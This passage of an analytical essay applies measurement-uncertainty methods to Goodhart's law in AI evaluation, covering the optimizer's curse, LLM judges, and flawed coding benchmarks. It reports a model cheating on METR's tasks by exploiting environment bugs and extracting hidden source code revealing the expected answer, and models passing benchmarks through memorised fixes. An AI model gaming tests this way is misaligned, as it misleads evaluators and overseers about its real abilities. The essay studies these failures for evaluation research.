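The limit at k = 2 is now 15.6, so a gap of 15 no longer counts as failure. But this verdict depends on how we treat the range:

| Treatment of the readings | Standard uncertainty added | Limit at k = 2 | Verdict |
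|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, R = 70 | none | 7.2 | failure |
| Triangular distribution | 4.9 | 12.2 | failure |
| Rectangular distribution | 6.9 | 15.6 | failure not established |
| Each reading tested separately | none | 7.2 | failure wherever R is below 77.8 |

It is also doubtful that a standard deviation makes sense here. For the uneven sheet, it could describe the spread of thickness across randomly chosen places. But nobody chooses a meaning of "good at arithmetic" at random, and no evidence will show that one meaning was correct all along. Steiner explicitly rejects treating different accounts of someone's values as uncertainty about which is the one true account.

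The school has to weigh the readings to make a decision, and it can put weights that add up to one into the same formula. But those weights would reflect the school's priorities rather than its evidence, so another school could use different weights without being mistaken.

Testing each reading separately avoids this problem. The gap is 27 for unfamiliar problems, far above the limit of 7.2, and 3 for calculation, which is below it. Drilling has therefore failed on some admissible readings and not on others. It would have failed on all of them if the highest score had been below 77.8. This seems more useful than the result from the rectangular distribution, because parents learn that their children calculate about as well as the marks suggest but are much worse at unfamiliar problems. However, testing this way often gives no single verdict. Someone also has to decide which readings are admissible,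 and if the list is broad enough, any proxy will pass on at least one of them. For example, if "good at arithmetic" can mean "good at this examination", R is 85 on that reading and the gap disappears.

The rectangular distribution has a further disadvantage. Before the drilling, pupils who calculated well were probably good at unfamiliar problems too, so it mattered little which reading the teachers used. Drilling separated the two skills and so created the uncertainty that now prevents us from calling it a failure. Steiner counts it as bad behaviour in itself if an AI pushes the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences, and a milder version of this worry applies to the school. Anyone who uses the definition should therefore measure the gap between the readings before and after optimisation, and treat an increase as a warning even if the gap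 stays within its limit.

### A time horizon that depends on what counts as cheating

A published evaluation shows how much the choice of definition can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. It wanted to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

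| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each interval is calculated for one treatment, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which treatment to choose. We also can't convert the range of estimates into a standard deviation, because the highest estimate has no upper limit and is higher than METR trusts its tasks to measure.

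It seems natural to describe the time horizon as an incompletely defined measurand, although METR doesn't use that term. "Tasks the model completes" could mean tasks it solves within the rules or tasks for which it gets a passing score by any means. A customer who wants working software cares about the first. The second might interest someone worried about what the model could do to a computer system, though these tasks weren't designed to measure that.

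However, a fuller definition wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Suppose we define the time horizon as what the model could do if it always tried to solve the task honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably gives too low a figure, since the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes probably gives too high a one. Discarding those attempts loses the data for several particularly informative long tasks. So part of the spread comes from missing evidence, which METR could obtain by fixing the bugs and running those tasks again. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a complete definition would have to specify them too.

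A score that counted cheating as success would be a clear case of Goodhart failure relative to METR's standard method. METR based its belief that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend.

### Automated tests and maintainers' judgments

METR's *Research Update* (2025) also compares automated tests of code with people's judgments. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the proposed changes by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work each, on average. Typical problems were missing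 tests and poor documentation, which the automated tests didn't check.

The reviewers in that study were not the maintainers. For a larger comparison in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score solutions to real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

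The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them, so the reference evaluator is noisy too. METR corrected for this by dividing the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68. This works like a calibration, with the old human changes as a standard whose assigned value is 100 percent. The automated score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

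That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent figure, which comes from 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. The two published gaps imply a corrected approval rate of about 33 percent, so the calibration adds about 3.3 points of uncertainty. The total uncertainty is √(2.7² + 3.3²), or 4.3 points, and the gap of 24.2 points is far above the k = 2 limit of 8.6 points.

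Part of the gap could come from the study's design. Except in a small check, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected, so before the correction the maintainers' score couldn't be higher than the automated one. But in the check, which covered failed changes for 27 problems, the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. The result also holds on a more lenient reading of the objective. METR tried accepting any change that a maintainer thought was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, and the scores were still roughly half those of the automated tests.

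The gap is real, but the definition also requires that optimisation caused it. A balance that has always read 30 mg too high isn't an example of Goodhart's law, and automated tests have likewise never measured documentation. In the 2025 study, the model couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them. Developers may have trained these models to pass similar tests, and METR suggests this could make them better at the kinds of work that tests can check. Neither study compares a model before and after such training.

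The nearest evidence is the trend across models. The maintainers' corrected scores improved by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is below the limit at k = 2. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Without the correction for noise, the difference across all models is 15.5 points, with a standard error of 4.6, which is above the limit. The corrected figure is the better guide, because if maintainers reject about a third of good changes, their uncorrected scores will rise more slowly than the automated ones even when the models improve equally by both measures. METR rightly calls the corrected figure weak evidence.

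Maintainers' standards may also change as AI agents write more of the code. The gap could then grow or shrink even if the models' work stayed the same. To check for this, METR could ask maintainers to review the same human-written changes again in each new study, as a laboratory reweighs the same reference weight to see whether its balance has drifted.

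## Where optimisation differs from measurement

A laboratory would weigh the customer's steel weight whatever the balance showed. Someone who optimises a proxy keeps whatever scored highest, so errors in the scores affect what they keep. The usual calculation of a standard uncertainty doesn't allow for this. People who judge an AI system or a school may also lack the independent methods and agreed references that a laboratory relies on.

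### Picking the highest score also picks the error

Suppose a company scores 1,000 candidates, such as job applicants or answers from a language model. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent across the candidates, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A metrologist would find nothing wrong with this test, because its errors average zero and the company correctly gives each score a standard uncertainty of 1.

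The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Quality and error have equal variance, so the winner's expected quality and expected error are each half of this, or 2.29, although the average error over all 1,000 candidates is zero.

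If the company reports the winner's quality as 4.58, the range at k = 2 is 2.58 to 6.58. Ranges calculated this way contain the true quality of about 95 percent of all candidates, but they contain the true quality of the winner only about 35 percent of the time.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, each estimated with an uncertainty of 1, the expected shortfall is 0.85. It is smaller when the options differ in true value. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

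The optimizer's curse makes people overestimate how good their choice is. It doesn't mean they chose badly, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. With an expected quality of 2.29, the company's winner is better than about 99 percent of the candidates, and there is no better way to choose from the scores. Under the reference-relative definition of Goodhart failure, which covers only overstated progress, the gap of 2.29 would still count, even though the test is unbiased and choosing by it helped a lot.

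Measurements can suffer from the same problem. If someone has ten laboratories weigh a gold ingot and sells it using the highest certificate, that certificate will overstate the mass by about 1.5 standard uncertainties on average. The difference is therefore in how people use the results, not in whether the quantity is physical. Optimisation consists mainly of choosing among results in this way, which laboratories seldom do.

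### What a correct prior can restore

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for a candidate's quality before anyone sees its score. If the company knows that quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, its best estimate of any candidate's quality is half the score. For the winner this gives 2.29, with a standard uncertainty of 0.71, so the range at k = 2 runs from about 0.9 to 3.7. This range is valid even for the winner, because it accounts for all the information in the scores, including which was highest.

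A metrologist could fairly say that the original 4.58 was not a proper GUM result, because the calculation left out what the company knew about how much candidates differ. With the right prior, selection does not bias the estimate.

The right prior is hard to get because the 1,000 scores show that quality and error together have a variance of about 2, but not how much comes from each. If quality accounts for 0.5 and error for 1.5, the winner's expected quality is only 1.15. Testing everyone again would help with errors that change from one test to the next, but not with errors that stay with a candidate, such as an examiner's lasting preference for neat handwriting. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior after selection.

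The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its variance. Roughly, errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the selection of candidates whose scores exceed a steadily rising threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, the expected quality of accepted candidates rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality, expected quality eventually falls back to the average for all candidates. A correct prior still gives a valid estimate in that case, but the estimate is that an accepted candidate is no better than one chosen at random.

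A simple bug can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score in place of the usual error. The fault raises the average score by only 0.01, but about 63 percent of groups of 1,000 candidates will include at least one that triggers it, and such a candidate will almost always win. If the company halves the winner's score of about 10, it will estimate a quality of about 5, although the candidate is probably close to average.

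*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. This advice is sensible but not sufficient here, because a random sample of 100 candidates would miss the bug about 90 percent of the time. Evaluators who use scores to choose candidates should therefore also check the ones they select, because the largest errors are concentrated among them.

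It isn't clear how common heavy tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined reward model scores for tens of thousands of texts and mostly found distributions consistent with light tails, but they caution that future reward models may differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection if the tails are heavy. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise to select more strictly than the top 49 percent.

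Kwa and colleagues also think that error and quality aren't really independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For normal distributions and a high threshold m, the expected goal among the accepted candidates is approximately

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as in the company's case. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which ensures that strict selection raises the goal. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a threshold of 4 picks out candidates whose expected quality is about −1. This could happen if applicants who train hardest for the test learn least about the job. They would win because of their errors,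 and the company would do better to choose at random.

### When the reference has the same fault

The company might ask a more careful reference evaluator to rescore the winner. If the reference's errors are independent of the test's, its average score for the winner is 2.29, so the company finds out how much too high the test's score was.

But suppose the test and the reference both overrate confident writing. Of the error variance of 1, let 0.64 come from this shared fault and 0.36 from the test alone, and let the reference have no other errors. Selection exploits both parts in proportion to their variance. The gap the company can see is 0.36 × 2.29, or 0.82, and the hidden error is 0.64 × 2.29, or 1.47. The company could also use the reference itself to choose the winner:

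| | Test chooses the winner | Reference chooses the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Score that decides the choice | 4.58 | 4.15 |
| Reference's score | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| Visible gap | 0.82 | none |
| Hidden error | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| True quality | 2.29 | 2.53 |

Choosing with the better evaluator produces a better winner. It also removes the visible gap while the hidden error grows, so someone who judged the process by the gap alone would think no error was left.

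Laboratories that calibrate with the same faulty block also share an error, but its size doesn't depend on how many sheets they measure. Under selection, the shared error in the winner's score grows with the number of candidates. Selecting from a million candidates instead of a thousand would raise the hidden error from 1.47 to about 2.2. Even with a thousand, the compatibility test can miss the error. The uncertainty of the difference between the two scores is 0.6, so the limit at k = 2 is 1.2, and a single winner with a gap of 0.82 passes.

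Researchers who use language models as judges calibrate them against human judgments, which can pass on human mistakes. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to put an interval around each score from models that judge images together with text. The paper acknowledges that biased labels will produce biased intervals, and that the method can't correct this.

Calibration can also go out of date when people optimise against the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's verdicts by using human labels to estimate how often it accepts correct and wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If it accepts 55 percent of a model's answers, then half of the model's answers are correct, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. Now suppose training makes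 the model's wrong answers more persuasive, and the judge accepts half of them. If half of the model's answers are still correct, the judge accepts 70 percent, and the old correction gives 71 percent correct. Lee and colleagues say their method stays unbiased when the test and calibration data differ, but this presumably requires the judge's two acceptance rates to stay the same. New human labels would fix the problem if people can recognise the persuasive wrong answers.

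### Can a better evaluator replace the true quality?

We know the hidden error is 1.47 only because we assumed a true quality at the start. The company has two scores for its winner, 4.58 and 3.76, and can't tell from them that the right figure is 2.29.

Research on automated judges often assumes a true score in theory but uses a substitute in practice. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of language models that act as judges, states that the true score is unobservable and so tests the judges against a "reference protocol". The protocol can be a set of expert labels, a combination of several people's judgments or a model chosen for the purpose, and any errors in it are treated as correct.

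One could define the hidden error without a true score, as the error that a still better evaluator would find. Suppose another evaluator shares only 0.25 of the test's error variance and, like the first reference, has no other errors. Its expected score for the winner is about 2.9, which exposes most of the error that the first reference missed. An even better evaluator would expose more. On this view, the claim that the reference's 3.76 is too high is a prediction that better evaluators would give lower scores.

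This works well when we can tell what makes an evaluator better before we see its verdict. For instance, a program may crash every 29 February, and a reviewer who tries more dates is more likely to notice. We don't need a number for the program's true quality to know that this reviewer is better. As with Millikan's value for the electron's charge, a realist will add that the extra checks work because there was already something to find, and in this case the realist is surely right.

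Using a better evaluator in place of the true quality works less well for judgments of value. Suppose two panels of doctors score medical answers. One panel gets more time and comes to prefer fuller answers, while the other spends more time with patients and comes to prefer shorter ones. Both panels know more than before, but they disagree more. If this continued, better evaluators would not approach a single score, so we couldn't give the hidden error a single figure like 1.47. We could still call a score too high if every improved panel would lower it, just as 530 µm was false for every part of the uneven sheet.

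### Independent methods and stable targets

Physicists found Millikan's error using X-rays, an independent method. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls such methods especially valuable for AI systems that do research. It's harder to find an independent method for judging whether advice is good. A panel of people, a rubric that people wrote and a model trained on people's ratings all depend on what people find convincing, so they aren't independent of one another.

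Some judgments do have more independent checks. A school can see whether its pupils cope with next year's mathematics, and a hospital can see whether patients who followed the advice recovered. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to language models used as judges, distinguishes convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same thing) from predictive validity (success in predicting related outcomes). Both can reveal faults that a panel of similar judges would share. But each outcome covers only part of what we want. A hospital that optimised its recovery rate could raise it by turning away the sickest patients.

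The difference also depends on what someone is measuring. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measurements of hardware, such as how much computation a system uses, can follow metrology, while measurements of behaviour such as scheming have more in common with psychological testing. This seems right, so metrology is a weaker guide to AI systems' behaviour, where most worries about Goodhart's law arise.

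Laboratories can also rely on physical laws to stay the same, so a correction for the expansion of steel will work next year and in another country. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators have to re-examine its validity each time. Optimisation makes this harder because it tends to create new contexts, as drilling did for the arithmetic examination.

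The reference may change too. A voltmeter disturbs the voltage it measures, but anyone who knows the circuit can calculate the disturbance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention recommendation systems, which can create addictive behaviour in their users. Suppose viewers rate a set of videos 50 out of 100, and after a year of recommendations they rate the same videos 70. If the company takes its viewers' current ratings as the reference, it will find that the proxy and the reference rose together and conclude that nothing went wrong.

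The company could keep the old ratings and compare the videos with those. This would show that the viewers' standards had moved, but not whether the new standards were worse. Someone who studies jazz for a year may also rate the same records higher, and most people would trust the later rating. To treat these cases differently, we need a view about which influences on people's judgment are legitimate. For example, we might ask whether the viewers would have agreed to the change if they had known in advance. Metrology has no equivalent of this question, because an object such as a steel weight cannot agree or object to being changed.

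### What gives a reference its standing

Metrologists can settle which kilogram to use because governments have agreed on a system for doing so. The Metre Convention, signed by seventeen states in 1875, created the BIPM. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, each country has a single national institute that maintains its measurement standards and links them to the international system of units. These institutes are independent of the companies that rely on them.

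Defining units by agreement works well partly because almost any stable unit would do. If governments had chosen a kilogram twice as heavy, we would write different numbers on bags of flour. But governments can't make a harmful medical answer good by agreeing to give it a high score. A convention can usefully settle which panel of doctors people will use for comparisons, but we can still ask whether the panel's judgments are good.

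AI evaluators have mostly had to gain standing by other means. SWE-bench Verified gained it through careful preparation and wide use. OpenAI released it in 2024 to replace a benchmark whose tests sometimes rejected correct solutions. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. AI developers then routinely reported their models' scores on it.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 of those problems, which one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. For 35.5 percent, the tests required details that weren't in the description. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. For another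 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that nobody had asked for.

The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a programmer who relied only on the descriptions could hardly score above 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent. But models could also pass flawed tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A developer who chose the highest-scoring model would therefore again be selecting partly for error, in this case error caused by exposure to the answers.

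The audit also shows that people can find faults in a reference without access to a true score. The engineers did this by comparing the tests with the descriptions and with solutions that should have passed. However, the faults they could find depended on which cases they examined. They looked at problems that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed solutions that had passed, and they found that the same benchmark accepted a lot of code they would have rejected.

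OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through skill, memory or tests that accept incomplete solutions.

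The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticise SWE-bench Verified, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That motive doesn't make the audit wrong. OpenAI published examples that others can check, and it was criticising a benchmark it had created itself. But such an audit would be easier to trust from an organisation with no model on the leaderboard.

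National metrology institutes could help with this. The National Physical Laboratory proposes that they test AI systems and provide standard data sets, and considers their independence a major advantage. It also admits that they work slowly, have less money than large technology companies and mostly lack expertise in the social effects of AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that the study of metrology for AI risk has only recently begun. Metrologists know how to work on the problems it identifies in current methods, which are a general lack of standardisation, repeatability and precision.

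JCGM's working group on the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. The workshop concluded that metrology and AI need shared terminology, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things. For example, a system that identifies pollen from images should report the uncertainty of each identification. This work is useful, but it applies where people already agree on what counts as a correct answer.

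An independent institute could check how consistently the panel of doctors scores the medical answers, whether the doctors have any stake in the model and whether their standards drift from year to year. That would give the panel some of a national laboratory's standing. The checks wouldn't settle whether a complete answer is better than a short one, and patients could reasonably expect a say in that.
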